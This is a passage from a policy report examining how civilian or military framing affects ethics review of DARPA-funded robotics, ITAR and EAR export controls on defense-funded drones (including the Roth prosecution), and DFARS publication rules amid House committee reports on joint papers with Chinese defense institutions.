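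Some of the protection for actors was physical. In 2022 DARPA required sensors to be safe for skin and eyes and to work from at least a meter away. By the final, a team's run ended immediately if its robot hit a casualty.

The hospital data came from a separate DARPA program called RITMO (Research Infrastructure for Trauma with Medical Observations). It covered 4,230 clinical cases in the first year and more than 8,000 by the third, with records from helicopters and trauma rooms. Competitors worked on the data inside a secure cloud system and could not download it. Because DARPA had removed the patients' identities and competitors never met them, the competitors were not doing human-subjects research. Gathering the data was human-subjects research, however competitors later used it, because it involved living, identifiable patients.

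DARPA treated de-identification as imperfect and told competitors to report any protected health information they found so that it could remove it. The rulebook says that the Army's recordings of simulated casualties may include faces, and competitors had to promise not to re-identify anyone or share the data. When asked whether a high school student on a team could use the contest for a science fair project, DARPA agreed, as long as the exhibit did not include the raw data.

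DARPA barred self-funded teams from using any human data in the contest beyond what it provided, which closed the gap that had let self-funded Robotics Challenge teams such as KAIST's avoid its conditions on human research. It reasoned that it could not supervise research by teams that were not under contract, and it advised them to consider simulations. This was tighter than the 2022 plan, which let competitors add existing datasets of their own, though DARPA would not pay for new research on people. The first season's rulebook already had a section on human-subjects rules (DARPA, 2023).

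The medical contest did get more ethics review than any of the robot projects in the earlier cases. Review began because the robots had to measure people, and the Defense Department's money made the supervision stricter. DARPA's description of the contest as medical or civilian was not the reason. The same actors would have needed the same protocol if DARPA had staged only ambushes and called it combat medicine. Using soldiers as casualties would have added the instruction's safeguards against pressure from superiors, but those depend on who the volunteers are. By the test used throughout this report, the civilian framing did not weaken the review.

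The review was not meant to consider how soldiers might use the sensors in combat. The first gate rewarded machines that quickly found living people in smoke, darkness and rubble, and DARPA noted that sensors able to see through rubble would have an advantage. Soldiers could use much the same ability to find an enemy in a ruined building. DARPA presents the sensors as help for medics, and the combat use is an inference from the technology. But the Common Rule tells boards to leave out long-range effects of this sort, so even a board member who thought of it could not properly have counted it against the study.

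### Surgical robots and medic robots

DARPA's next medical contest may raise harder questions about test subjects. DARPA's *Surgical*, the web page for a competition that Pamplin also manages, lists $3.5 million in prizes for robots that help trauma surgeons and eventually operate alone. This description also puts combat first. The robots are meant to fill the shortage of surgeons in "large-scale combat operations or mass casualty events", and DARPA then promises benefits for remote areas and national emergencies. Qualifying closed on 30 October 2026, and the scored competition is in March 2027.

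The page doesn't specify what the robots will operate on, and the ethics review required depends on this. Work on artificial bodies needs no ethics board, and neither does work on corpses, because the definition of a human subject covers only living individuals. Research on live animals would go to a separate animal research committee, and research on living patients would need full human-subjects review. Surgeons could also count as subjects if researchers study how they work with the machine, as could patients whose recorded operations are used as training examples. These requirements are the same whether the contest is called civilian or military.

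Describing a robot as medical can increase oversight, though, by bringing in another regulator, at least once someone wants to sell it. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a product is a medical device largely by its intended use, which it infers partly from the maker's claims. A company that sells a robotic arm for surgery therefore invites scrutiny that it would avoid by selling the same arm for factory work.

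DARPA makes few if any civilian claims for some of its medical robotics. *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026) reports on a call to small businesses for swarms of small robots that could drag a wounded soldier ten meters to a litter, inject drugs, or link themselves into a tourniquet. DARPA said it wanted them because large-scale combat would overwhelm the military's medical system. The openly military purpose would not exempt a trial on volunteers from ethics review, and the review would probably be stricter than the Triage Challenge's because these robots would touch and inject people, which the triage robots were forbidden to do.

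### A robot that studies nobody

Pamplin's slides use the heading "Live Chain" for a group of DARPA programs that help keep soldiers alive, including a battlefield anesthetic and a blood substitute that needs no refrigeration. The name seems to play on "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. The list also includes RACER, which aims to make driverless ground vehicles faster and more resilient over rough terrain.

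A vehicle like this could carry the wounded, or just as easily ammunition or a gun. Engineers who test one on empty ground gather no information about any living person, so the project has no human subjects and doesn't need ethics board review. This is true whether the vehicle is listed among life-saving programs or among weapons.

The same pattern appears in OFFSET, the offensive swarm program. Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload, which is information about a living individual, so their study falls within the definition. A board reviewing it would consider the commander's stress and privacy, but not the "verified hostile" whom the swarm was practicing to neutralize. Because review depends on contact with people and not on how dangerous the result might be, a project with a gentle purpose can easily face heavier review than one with a violent purpose.

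### Checks that look at later use

DARPA has given certain programs, especially in brain interfaces and gene editing, panels of outside experts on "ethical, legal and social implications". In 2014 a National Research Council committee, working at DARPA's request, recommended that agencies screen proposed military research for such issues and keep monitoring it as the work went on. But the panels can only advise, and no statute obliges DARPA to appoint one, so a program manager first has to think that a program raises hard questions. A robot presented as a rescuer may seem to raise fewer of them than one presented as a scout, so framing could matter more to whether a panel is appointed than to an ethics board's review.

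Stanford University created a stronger form of ethics review, the Ethics and Society Review, for its own grants. Researchers who wanted money from a university program for AI research had to write a statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A faculty panel from several disciplines discussed the statement with them, and Stanford released the money only after they had finished the process. Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the review, published its first-year results in 2021. All of the researchers they surveyed were willing to go through it again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often.

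Those numbers are encouraging but uncertain. The sample was so small that the true figure behind the 58% could plausibly be anything from 37% to 77%, and there was no comparison group. Researchers who depend on the university for grants also have some reason to speak well of its procedures. The most useful finding is probably that busy scientists put up with the process, though this doesn't establish that any project became safer.

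The third check is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 rule on autonomous weapons. A January 2023 revision kept the basic scheme, in which senior officials review certain weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The directive does not cover the Robotics Challenge machines, RoboScout's drones or a RACER vehicle without a gun. If someone later built the triage sensors into a weapon that chose its own targets, the review would start then, long after the university's part was over, regardless of whether the original grant had mentioned medics or snipers.

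### Should ethics boards judge military use?

There are good objections to the obvious remedy of deleting the sentence about long-range effects and letting institutional review boards weigh military use. Board members know about consent forms, drug doses and data security, but few know anything about targeting or the laws of war. Their rules give them no standard for deciding when a sensor is too useful to an army, so the outcome would depend on who sat on the board. A board that could refuse a study over its remote consequences could also refuse one on policing or abortion because members disliked where the findings might lead. Boards would also still miss the projects that matter most here, such as the RACER vehicle, because those projects never come before them.

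Supporters of broader review can accept all of this and still argue that a limit on one committee doesn't justify having no committee. They add that Stanford avoided most of these problems by setting up a separate panel to review projects that requested funding, whether or not they involved human subjects. Its members worked with researchers on ways to reduce the risks, which makes political disagreement somewhat less heated.

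The objection is correct about ethics boards. A different body could do the review, as the reply claims, but this would be harder than the reply suggests. The Stanford panel started from the researchers' own account of their risks, and a team that thinks of its robot as a rescue tool may in good faith leave out the uses that worry critics. Experienced reviewers would catch some of those omissions, particularly if they also read the sponsor's solicitation, where the military purpose tends to be plain.

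The other difficulty is the source of the money. Stanford could set a condition because it was awarding its own funds. To do the same for a DARPA award, a university would have to hold up money that DARPA had already offered, and its roboticists could object that competing universities had no such rule. DARPA could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same review of every applicant, but it would then be asking universities to question the military uses it was funding.

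## Export control of defense-funded drones and robots

Ethics boards may not consider what an army could later do with a finished robot. Export controls address that concern by limiting which foreigners can get militarily useful equipment and know-how. Which rules apply can depend on how a project's contracts and design documents describe it, and the public seldom sees those documents.

### Two lists

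Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department runs the ITAR, which covers items on the 21-category US Munitions List. Drones are in Category VIII with aircraft, and ground robots are in Category VII with vehicles, whether they move on wheels, tracks or legs. *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a January interim rule, confirmed that exporters must check an unmanned ground vehicle against Category VII even if the public calls it a robot.

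The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the EAR, which cover most other goods and technology. Its Commerce Control List includes civilian products with military uses and some less sensitive military equipment.

Exporting a Munitions List item requires a State Department license for almost every destination, with some exemptions. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the need for a license depends on the item, the country, the end user and the end use. If regulators move a small drone from the Munitions List to the EAR, a lab may be able to take it to a conference in Zurich without a license. The drone would still be controlled, and the lab would need a license to send it to a Chinese military university.

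### Foreign students and the research exclusion

An export can happen without anything leaving the country. The appeals opinion in *United States v. Roth* (Martin, 2011) quotes the ITAR definition then in force, under which giving a foreign person controlled technical data was an export "whether in the United States or abroad". The EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States in much the same way and call it a "deemed export". The rules cover these releases because a student who has learned to build a guidance system can take that knowledge home without taking any parts. Technical data includes the drawings, plans and instructions needed to design, build, test or repair a defense article, so a sketch on a laboratory whiteboard can qualify. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, but most foreign doctoral students are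 on temporary visas.

A robotics lab could hardly function if it needed a license for each of them. Most labs avoid this through the exclusion for fundamental research, a category defined by NSDD-189. In the EAR, the exclusion is section 734.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Such results fall outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. SLAC's *Fundamental Research* quotes the section's definition, which covers work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

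The ITAR counterpart is in section 120.34, on the public domain. According to the text reproduced by Oklahoma State University, a university loses this protection if the US government funds the work and specific controls on access and dissemination apply to it, or if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publishing the results.

Neither version depends on whether the work is for civilians. A team studying how a drone could find a hidden gunman keeps the exclusion if it publishes freely, while a team building an avalanche rescue drone loses it if the sponsor can hold back the results. The paper doesn't have to be published, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* extend the term to research intended for publication "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not".

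Berkeley Lab tells its staff that the fundamental research exclusion covers only technical data, so publishing a paper about a robot doesn't exempt the robot itself from export controls. Staff also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the nationality of the team, even if they are free to publish. SLAC warns that the exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that a lab brings in to do the research. If a company lends the lab an export-controlled infrared camera with a technical manual, the manual stays controlled whatever the lab publishes afterwards.

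### The sentence in the contract

As of July 2026, Category VIII(f) of *The United States Munitions List*, in the government's online text (eCFR), covers "Developmental aircraft funded by the Department of Defense" through a contract or other funding authorization, along with parts specially designed for them.

The entry covers aircraft based on who funded them, regardless of size, range or weapons. When the State Department (2016) reviewed the category, it rejected a commenter's request to limit the entry to the kinds of aircraft the list already names, such as bombers and attack helicopters. A two-kilogram quadrotor can therefore be on the Munitions List simply because the Army paid for the prototype.

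A note to VIII(f) excludes three kinds of aircraft: those already in production, those the State Department has ruled subject to the EAR in a commodity jurisdiction determination, and those the Defense Department's contract or funding authorization identifies "as being developed for both civil and military applications".

That last exception gives a civilian description direct legal force. The State Department added it in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) after a commenter warned of a "chilling effect" if the products of defense-funded fundamental research landed on the Munitions List. The department also distinguished the research from the aircraft. Research without restrictions on access or publication stays in the public domain even if the government pays for it, but an aircraft developed under a Defense Department contract is on the list unless a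 separate exception applies.

A second note limits the exception, which doesn't help any item that the Munitions List names elsewhere. For drones, the most important of those entries are:

- drones specially designed to incorporate a defense article, such as a military sensor;
- aircraft that carry weapons or whose designers meant them to deliver munitions;
- flight control systems with "swarming capability", meaning that drones coordinate with one another and adapt in real time without human input;
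- flight control systems that change course by themselves to reduce the risk from hostile threats.

Contract wording cannot take these items off the list. The swarming entry matters for programs like OFFSET, the offensive swarm program, because a controller that met the entry's definition would stay on the list even if the contract described civilian uses such as parcel delivery.

The same exception, in nearly the same words, accompanies other entries for equipment in development. The table sets eight of them beside VIII(f).

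| Entry | Developmental item with Defense Department funding | Contracts covered |
|---|---|---|
| II(a)(5) | Guns above .50 caliber | From 23 January 2021 |
| III(a)(10) | Ammunition | From 23 January 2021 |
| VIII(f) | Aircraft, including drones | From 16 April 2014 |
| X(a)(8) | Personal protective equipment | From 5 January 2015 |
| X(b) | Exoskeletons | After 20 January 2026 |
| XI(a)(7) | Electronic equipment and systems | From 1 July 2015 |
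| XII(b)(7) | Lasers | From 12 October 2017 |
| XII(c)(10) | Infrared and other imaging systems | From 12 October 2017 |
| XII(d)(6) | Guidance and navigation systems | From 12 October 2017 |

Roboticists may encounter the electronics and guidance entries more often than the aircraft entry, because so much of a robot is circuit boards, sensors and navigation equipment. The electronics entry covers contracts from July 2015, the month after the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, so DARPA bought its Atlas humanoids too early for a dual-application sentence to matter under that entry.

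### Documents and "specially designed"

Many entries cover an item only if it was "specially designed" for a listed purpose. The State Department adopted its definition of the term, now section 120.41 of the ITAR, in the same 2013 rule. An item meets the definition if its development gave it the properties that the entry controls. A part, accessory or piece of software also meets it if it is for use in or with a defense article.

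The definition of "specially designed" would otherwise cover a great deal, so it excludes some parts and software. A part is excluded if an equivalent part is already in production for a product that is not on the Munitions List. It is also excluded if its developers knew it would go into both listed and unlisted products, or if they made it for general use with no particular product in mind.

The last two releases apply only if the developer has documents from the time of development that together show what it knew or intended. These can include design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts. The State Department repeated this requirement in January 2025 when discussing the rules for government demonstration aircraft, under which certain parts can come off the list only "with contemporaneous documentation".

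A press release written after a project ends therefore can't help release a part from export control. Oregon State University's account of firefighting and parcel drones, for example, appeared after the OFFSET contract had ended. A mention of firefighting in the original design plan might have helped, if the part also met the rest of the test.

This route is easier to use than the sentence in the contract, since a company can write its own design plan and exporters normally classify their own products. But it covers less, because it can release a motor controller or a piece of software but not a complete aircraft that falls under VIII(f).

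### One quadrotor, two contracts

Suppose a university lab signs a DARPA contract in 2027 to build a four-rotor drone that flies through forests without GPS. The drone is an unarmed prototype designed around ordinary cameras. It doesn't fly in a swarm, and the lab uses no classified information to build it. The contract lets the team publish freely and hire students of any nationality. The lab ends up with a navigation algorithm that it will publish, the drone itself, and drawings and tuning data that it has no plan to publish.

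In the first version, the contract doesn't mention civilian uses. The algorithm comes from fundamental research and the lab intends to publish it, so the ITAR don't restrict it, and a Chinese doctoral student can work on it and present it abroad. The status of working code is less clear than that of the written method. The EAR exclusion explicitly mentions software, while the ITAR definition refers to "information", so a lab that shares code without publishing it has a weaker case that the ITAR don't apply.

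The lab's aircraft is developmental and funded by the Defense Department. Category VIII(f) of the U.S. Munitions List covers it because it isn't in production, the State Department hasn't ruled on it, and the contract doesn't identify it as being developed for both civil and military use. The lab therefore needs a State Department license to ship it to a partner in Germany. The list also covers the mounting frame that the lab machined for the aircraft, but not the store-bought propellers, because commercial drones use the same ones.

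The drawings come under VIII(i), which covers technical data directly related to the aircraft in the entries above it. The lab can't rely on the research exclusion because it doesn't intend to publish the drawings. Showing them to the Chinese student would be an export, and the State Department has a policy of refusing licenses for China.

In the second version, the contract is identical except for one sentence stating that the lab is developing the aircraft for both civil and military applications, such as forest surveys and reconnaissance. The algorithm's status doesn't change. The vehicle and its drawings move from the Munitions List to the EAR, because the exception applies and no other entry on the list describes the vehicle. The lab still has to classify the vehicle under the EAR and check the destination. Whether the Chinese student may see the drawings now depends on how the EAR classify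 the drone and its technology. The student may well be allowed to see drawings of a modest civilian-grade quadrotor, but the lab would need a license to share drawings of one that Commerce classifies as military.

| | Contract without the sentence | Contract with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, for publication | No license needed | No license needed |
| Vehicle | Munitions List, VIII(f) | EAR |
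| Unpublished drawings and data | Munitions List, VIII(i) | EAR |

The lab's custom flight computer could fall under XI(a)(7) by itself, because it is electronic equipment whose development the Defense Department funded. A careful contract officer would make the sentence cover the electronics as well as the aircraft.

If DARPA's contract with the lab included a clause letting the agency block publication, the algorithm would lose the exclusion under both contracts. If DARPA asked for three quadrotors that coordinate without human input, their flight control system could fall under the swarming entry, and the sentence would not exempt the system.

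Unlike most of the civilian descriptions in the earlier cases, the sentence changes the fact that triggers the rule. Without it in the contract, the stricter Munitions List controls would apply, even if the lab never called the quadrotor military.

The DARPA-funded RoboScout team flew custom-built drones in the Triage Challenge. If any of them counted as developmental aircraft, their status under VIII(f) would have depended on whether the award said they were being developed for both civil and military use. That statement would have been accurate, since DARPA wanted the triage tools for soldiers and civilians. A self-funded team that built the same drone would not have needed it, because VIII(f) applies only to aircraft that the Defense Department funds.

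### The Roth case

The best-known prosecution of a professor under these rules shows that describing research as civilian achieves little when the contract contradicts the description. John Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and studied plasma, an electrically charged gas. He also owned a minority share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company where his former student Daniel Sherman was a principal.

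In October 2003 the Air Force asked for proposals for plasma actuators, which would help steer a small military drone by changing the airflow around it. The company won the contract in May 2004, with Roth as a consultant. The first phase was design, and the second was testing in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate sponsored the work, according to the prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie in *Government's Trial Brief*.

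Sherman told Roth early on that the funding was coded 6.2, for applied research, and Roth knew this implied export controls. Roth later signed a subcontract acknowledging that the controls covered the second phase. The contract also incorporated rules that barred foreign nationals from the project.

Roth nevertheless wanted two of his graduate students on the project, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected. They agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without it, but Dai eventually got the weekly reports. Dai also used the Force Stand, a rig the team had developed to test the actuators, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it several times.

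When Roth proposed that Nourgostar take over from Dai, a university administrator sent Roth to Robin Witherspoon, the export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase to China. On 16 May 2006 Roth flew there to lecture, carrying a printed weekly report, a flash drive with more reports, and a laptop with a proposal to DARPA that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the files in China, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's e-mail address. According to *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, by the Air Force historian Kidwell, the FBI and Air Force investigators opened a joint investigation that same month.

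In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department. The Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data and the Force Stand were not defense articles because the project would first have tested the actuators on a commercially available aircraft, and he had left before anyone put them on any aircraft. Martin, writing for the court, answered that the rules cover every stage of a defense project from design onward. The deciding fact was that "the final objective of this project was incorporating plasma actuators into military drones".

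Roth couldn't have called the project basic research in the budget sense, since he knew it was funded under 6.2, the Defense Department's budget code for applied research. That code alone didn't rule out the fundamental research exclusion, but the contract's controls on reports and ban on foreign nationals did. The appeals court never discussed the exclusion.

Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew exporting them was unlawful, which the export lawyer Burns (2011) called the looser of the rules that appeals courts had adopted. Good faith was still a defense, because the trial judge told the jury that a person who sincerely believed the exports were legal did not act willfully. That belief was hard for Roth to claim after his own university had warned him.

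A contract sentence stating that the work has both civil and military applications probably wouldn't protect Roth today. The Air Force would have to include it in a contract for steering military drones, which seems unlikely. The current list also includes flight control systems and effectors that work without moving surfaces, which arguably covers plasma actuators, so the exception would not apply to them.

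### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A new developmental entry covers exoskeletons, frames that a person wears for extra strength or support. In the interim rule of January 2025, officials wrote that developmental exoskeletons provide a critical military advantage. They included the "standard exclusions" from the other developmental entries to give industry advance notice and to avoid controlling products without such an advantage. The contract sentence therefore matters for medical robotics. If the Army funds an exoskeleton after 20 January 2026 that could help soldiers carry loads and stroke patients walk, the device is on the Munitions List unless the contract mentions the patients, which normally keeps it off.

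The interim rule also covered aircraft that the Defense Department funds jointly with another agency. Parts designed only for such an aircraft can stay under VIII(f), so having a civilian co-sponsor does not remove the need for a sentence in the contract stating that the aircraft is being developed for both civil and military use.

The State Department's final rule of August 2025, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), took effect on 15 September. It kept a new entry for underwater drones above 3,000 pounds that can run for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles without human interaction. Commenters objected that oceanographers and oil companies used such vehicles, including some models of the HUGIN from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. Officials agreed that the vehicles had civilian uses but kept the control because a buyer could easily turn one that large into a weapon, or a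 platform for delivering weapons, after the sale.

The State Department then added a license exemption for vehicles of up to 8,000 pounds on temporary trips abroad for certain civil purposes. The exemption doesn't cover transfers of ownership, registration or control to a foreigner. The law-firm blog that carries Wise, Leonard and Schlegel's *Department of State Issues Final Rule, Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR* (2025) has since reported that the department issued an interim rule on 18 September 2026, effective 19 October, that narrows the controls on certain underwater drones.

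An underwater drone is listed because of its size and endurance, and gets relief when its owner uses it for civilian work and keeps possession of it. A developmental aircraft is listed because of who funds it, and can be removed because of the future use stated in its contract. A misleading description does less damage under the rules for underwater drones, because the American owner still has the vehicle afterwards.

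*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the major November 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, concerns computer chips and overseas data centers, not drones or robots.

### Could people abuse the sentence?

The case for the exception is strong. Without it, if a company took Army money to help develop a crop-survey drone, the drone would be regulated as a munition until production began. The company couldn't show an unpublished drawing of it to a French engineer without State Department approval, and might reasonably turn the Army down. The Defense Department often wants commercial firms and universities to work on its problems, and foreign customers help pay for what they build. The exception also spares the State Department from licensing items that give no real military advantage.

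The worry is that the standard is easy to meet. The exception doesn't define "civil applications" or require proof of a civilian customer, and almost every robot has a civilian use. Scouting drones can survey forests, and machines that find soldiers in rubble can find earthquake victims. A contract officer could therefore truthfully add the sentence to the contract for almost any unarmed project. The negotiators also have reasons to want it, since the university can put foreign students on the project more easily and the company can sell abroad sooner. The State Department, which runs the Munitions List, isn't a party to the contract.

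The second note guards against the worst cases by keeping named items on the list whatever the contract says. Weapons, swarm controllers and drones built around military equipment stay controlled. But the developmental entries exist largely to catch new technology that the rest of the list doesn't yet describe, and a dual-application sentence in the contract exempts that technology. Officials can add an entry once they recognize a danger, as they did with exoskeletons, but the first projects may have left the Munitions List by then.

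Other factors also limit abuse. Defense Department officials have to agree to the wording, and the department has its own reasons to keep promising technology away from rivals. Items that leave the Munitions List move to the EAR, under which Commerce can still require a license for China. The exception matters mainly during development, because VIII(f) stops applying once an aircraft enters production, but university projects usually don't go beyond development.

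No known case shows a university, company or contract officer using the sentence to get a plainly military robot off the Munitions List. The recorded complaints, which commenters made to the State Department in 2013 and 2016, were that VIII(f) covered too much. In Roth's case, the contract imposed the controls and the professor ignored them.

This is weak evidence that abuse is rare. The public record of a contract usually leaves out the clauses, as it did for OFFSET, so outsiders can't tell which projects have the sentence, and nobody appears to have published a count. Finding out would require getting the contracts for defense-funded drones since April 2014 and comparing each one that has the sentence with its solicitation. If a solicitation lists only battlefield uses but the contract promises civil applications, that would be a good reason to ask who wanted the change.

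## Publication rules and joint papers with Chinese defense institutions

The contract that determines whether a university's drone counts as a munition can also determine whether its researchers may publish their results. In both cases, "fundamental research" is the most important label. A US House committee has blamed that label for allowing American military money to support papers written with Chinese defense laboratories.

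### Who can hold back a paper

University researchers with a Defense Department grant for fundamental research normally need nobody's permission to publish, under the 1985 directive NSDD-189.

Contracts are different. They come under the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's rulebook for buying goods and services. Under clause 252.204-7000, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related program, outside its own organization. The ban has three exceptions:

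- The contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, has approved the release in writing beforehand.
- The information was already public.
- The officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. The project must involve no "covered defense information", meaning unclassified information that the department requires contractors to protect, and the contracting office must have negotiated its scope with the contractor and the researchers.

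The clause covers more than papers. A professor bound by it would need approval before emailing raw data to a co-author at another university, whether in Boston or Beijing.

Under DFARS, a request for approval to release information must describe the information, the medium and the purpose. It must reach the contracting officer at least ten business days before the planned release, but the officer has no deadline for answering. Contractors must put a similar requirement in their subcontracts, and a subcontractor's request goes through the main contractor. A university working under a defense company, as Oregon State did in the OFFSET swarm program, could therefore need the company to forward its request, unless the officer had ruled that the campus work was fundamental research.

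The department changed the clause to deal with fundamental research in August 2013. It had first proposed the change two years earlier, in a larger rule on protecting unclassified information, but split it off because the change concerned releasing information rather than safeguarding it (Department of Defense, 2013).

### How officials make the choice

Officials usually decide whether research is fundamental before they make the award. The agency can announce in its solicitation which work it expects to be fundamental, as DARPA did for the Robotics Challenge by budget code and place of work. If the agency awards a grant, the DFARS clause does not apply. If it awards a contract that includes the clause, the contracting office negotiates the scope and the contracting officer decides whether to determine in writing that the work is fundamental.

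The clause's restrictions apply in full unless someone obtains the determination, even if the project is harmless. A university that accepts the clause can also lose the export-control exclusion for its results.

As with the export exclusion, a humanitarian purpose isn't among the criteria, though a rescue label might make an officer more relaxed about the project.

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the system is too loose in practice because individual investigators or program managers often decide what counts as fundamental research. In its account, both have a reason to choose that label regardless of the work's military uses, since researchers want to publish and program managers want as many applicants as possible. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the report doesn't identify a project that was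 wrongly labeled fundamental, and it concedes that many of the collaborations it criticizes may be legal.

### What the House committee counted

The committee's first report on the subject came out in September 2024, after a yearlong investigation with the House education committee. Tang (2024) reported in *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says* that the committee identified about 8,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 by American researchers with Defense Department or intelligence funding and Chinese co-authors. The committee listed target tracking and networks for operating drones among the subjects with direct military uses.

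The report also criticized joint institutes that American universities had set up in China. Georgia Tech, which had already announced that it would leave its institute in Shenzhen, replied that the institute taught students and did no research. The University of California, Berkeley, was giving up its share of another institute in the same city. Its vice chancellor for research said Berkeley's staff did only research whose results they shared openly.

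*Fox in the Henhouse* covers only the Defense Department. Committee staff searched Dimensions, a commercial publication database, for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged the department's funding or support and had Chinese partners. They then checked the partners, mainly in Chinese-language sources, for links to military projects, weapons companies and state programs that recruit scientists abroad.

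Of the roughly 1,400 papers identified, just over half involved institutions that the committee considers part of China's defense research and industrial base. These include military bodies, state arms companies, laboratories with a defense designation, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close military ties. They also include universities that China's defense industry regulator helps to run. The committee counts 58 of these, including large general universities such as Shanghai Jiao Tong and Sun Yat-sen.

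Other figures vary between accounts. The report mentions over 300 Defense Department grants, while the Associated Press' *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* gives some 700 grants worth more than $2.5 billion. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), gives about 800 defense-linked papers instead of "over 700". The $2.5 billion is the full value of the grants, and a grant normally pays for much more than one joint paper.

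The method also can't show what the American money paid for. A paper with ten authors may thank the Navy because one of them holds a Navy grant, and the Chinese co-author may have worked on a different part with Chinese funds. The committee acknowledges that it couldn't always trace the money, because many papers thanked the department without giving a grant number. It gives no total for all defense-funded papers, so readers can't tell whether 1,400 is a large share.

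*Containment Breach*, a later investigation of the Energy Department by the House Select Committee on the CCP, counted about 4,350 papers with Chinese partners over the same two years. About 2,200 of them were defense-linked, which is also about half. This suggests that the share depends mostly on how many Chinese research institutions the committee classes as defense-linked, and not on how carefully the Defense Department chooses its grantees.

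### Swarms and moving targets

Most of the committee's examples concern materials, semiconductors and optics. Three are about robots or the search for moving targets.

| Paper | Institutions named | American funders | Military use, according to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential decision-making, 2025 | University of Texas at Austin, Arizona State, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Beihang | Office of Naval Research, Army Research Office, NASA | Autonomous systems, electronic warfare, cyber defense |
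| Coordinating robot swarms, 2023 | Beihang | The Navy office's global branch | Autonomous systems that work without GPS or reliable communications |
| Finding moving targets, 2023 | University of Michigan, Beihang | Army Research Office, a nuclear security agency | Locating electronic signals, search patterns for drone swarms |

Beihang University in Beijing is one of the Seven Sons. In 2001 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations, because of its work on rockets and unmanned aircraft.

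The Texas and Arizona State paper, *On the detection of Markov decision processes*, is named for a mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes are partly random. The title doesn't show that the Navy's grant was for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems", but USAspending.gov listed that purpose. The committee adds that the project may have broken the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from bilateral work with China without special permission, but it doesn't report any ruling on this.

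The swarm paper is weaker evidence about American universities, because the committee names none as a partner. The committee also doesn't show that the Chinese military used the results of any of the three papers. Its best evidence of a benefit to China comes from another field. A document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering credits a 12-year partnership with an American materials scientist, who had also worked on defense-funded research, with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. The document may exaggerate the scientist's importance because it honors a foreign partner, but it is a Chinese state body's own description of the military value.

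### The universities' reply

Universities and research institutes mainly argued that the work was allowed and useful. Carnegie Science, whose geophysicist had held posts in China while working on Pentagon-backed research, told the Associated Press that the work was fundamental, public and "entirely unclassified". It also denied that the Pentagon had paid for the work, saying the National Science Foundation had funded it instead. The Chinese embassy called the committee's report groundless.

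The claim that the work was allowed is largely correct. The Associated Press noted that federal law didn't prohibit research with the listed Chinese organizations. The Defense Department had begun reviewing the foreign ties of fundamental research applicants in June 2023, but its rules at the time prohibited only active participation in a "malign" foreign talent program, roughly a recruitment scheme that rewards a scientist for conduct such as passing on American research without permission. For work with a Chinese military university, the department asked for or recommended measures to reduce the risk.

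In October 2025, two university associations, the AAU for leading research universities and the APLU for public universities, argued in a letter to Congress that Americans gain more from many collaborations, including some with China, than from cutting all ties. They also argued that the existing safeguards were working. According to the American Institute of Physics, they defended the department's project-by-project reviews as well. They said joint work shows where China and others are already ahead. But in another letter, they supported extending the research security policy that Congress had adopted the year before. In November, two publishers' associations, STM and AAP (2025), warned that the committee's proposed law would damage the open exchange on which scientific progress depends.

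The committee's best answer is that a partner gets more than the published paper, including raw data, failed experiments, early drafts and the chance to question leading experts. This is convincing for a case like the joint laboratory on high-speed flight that a Duke University professor ran with Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons. It is less convincing for a mathematics paper, where most of the value is in the published proof. Ending joint papers also does not stop people from using published research. Unitree's founder drew on the published work of Penn's roboticists without being their co-author.

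The committee points out that nobody has studied whether Americans learn as much from these projects as the Chinese do. Nobody has measured the loss either, which is presumably why the committee recommended that the department conduct damage assessments.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Before *Fox in the Henhouse* appeared, Congress had barred the department from funding fundamental research done with institutions on the "Section 1286 list", the department's register of foreign bodies that threaten the security of its research. The ban was part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The Department of War says the ban took effect in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, so it came too late to apply to any of the papers the committee counted.

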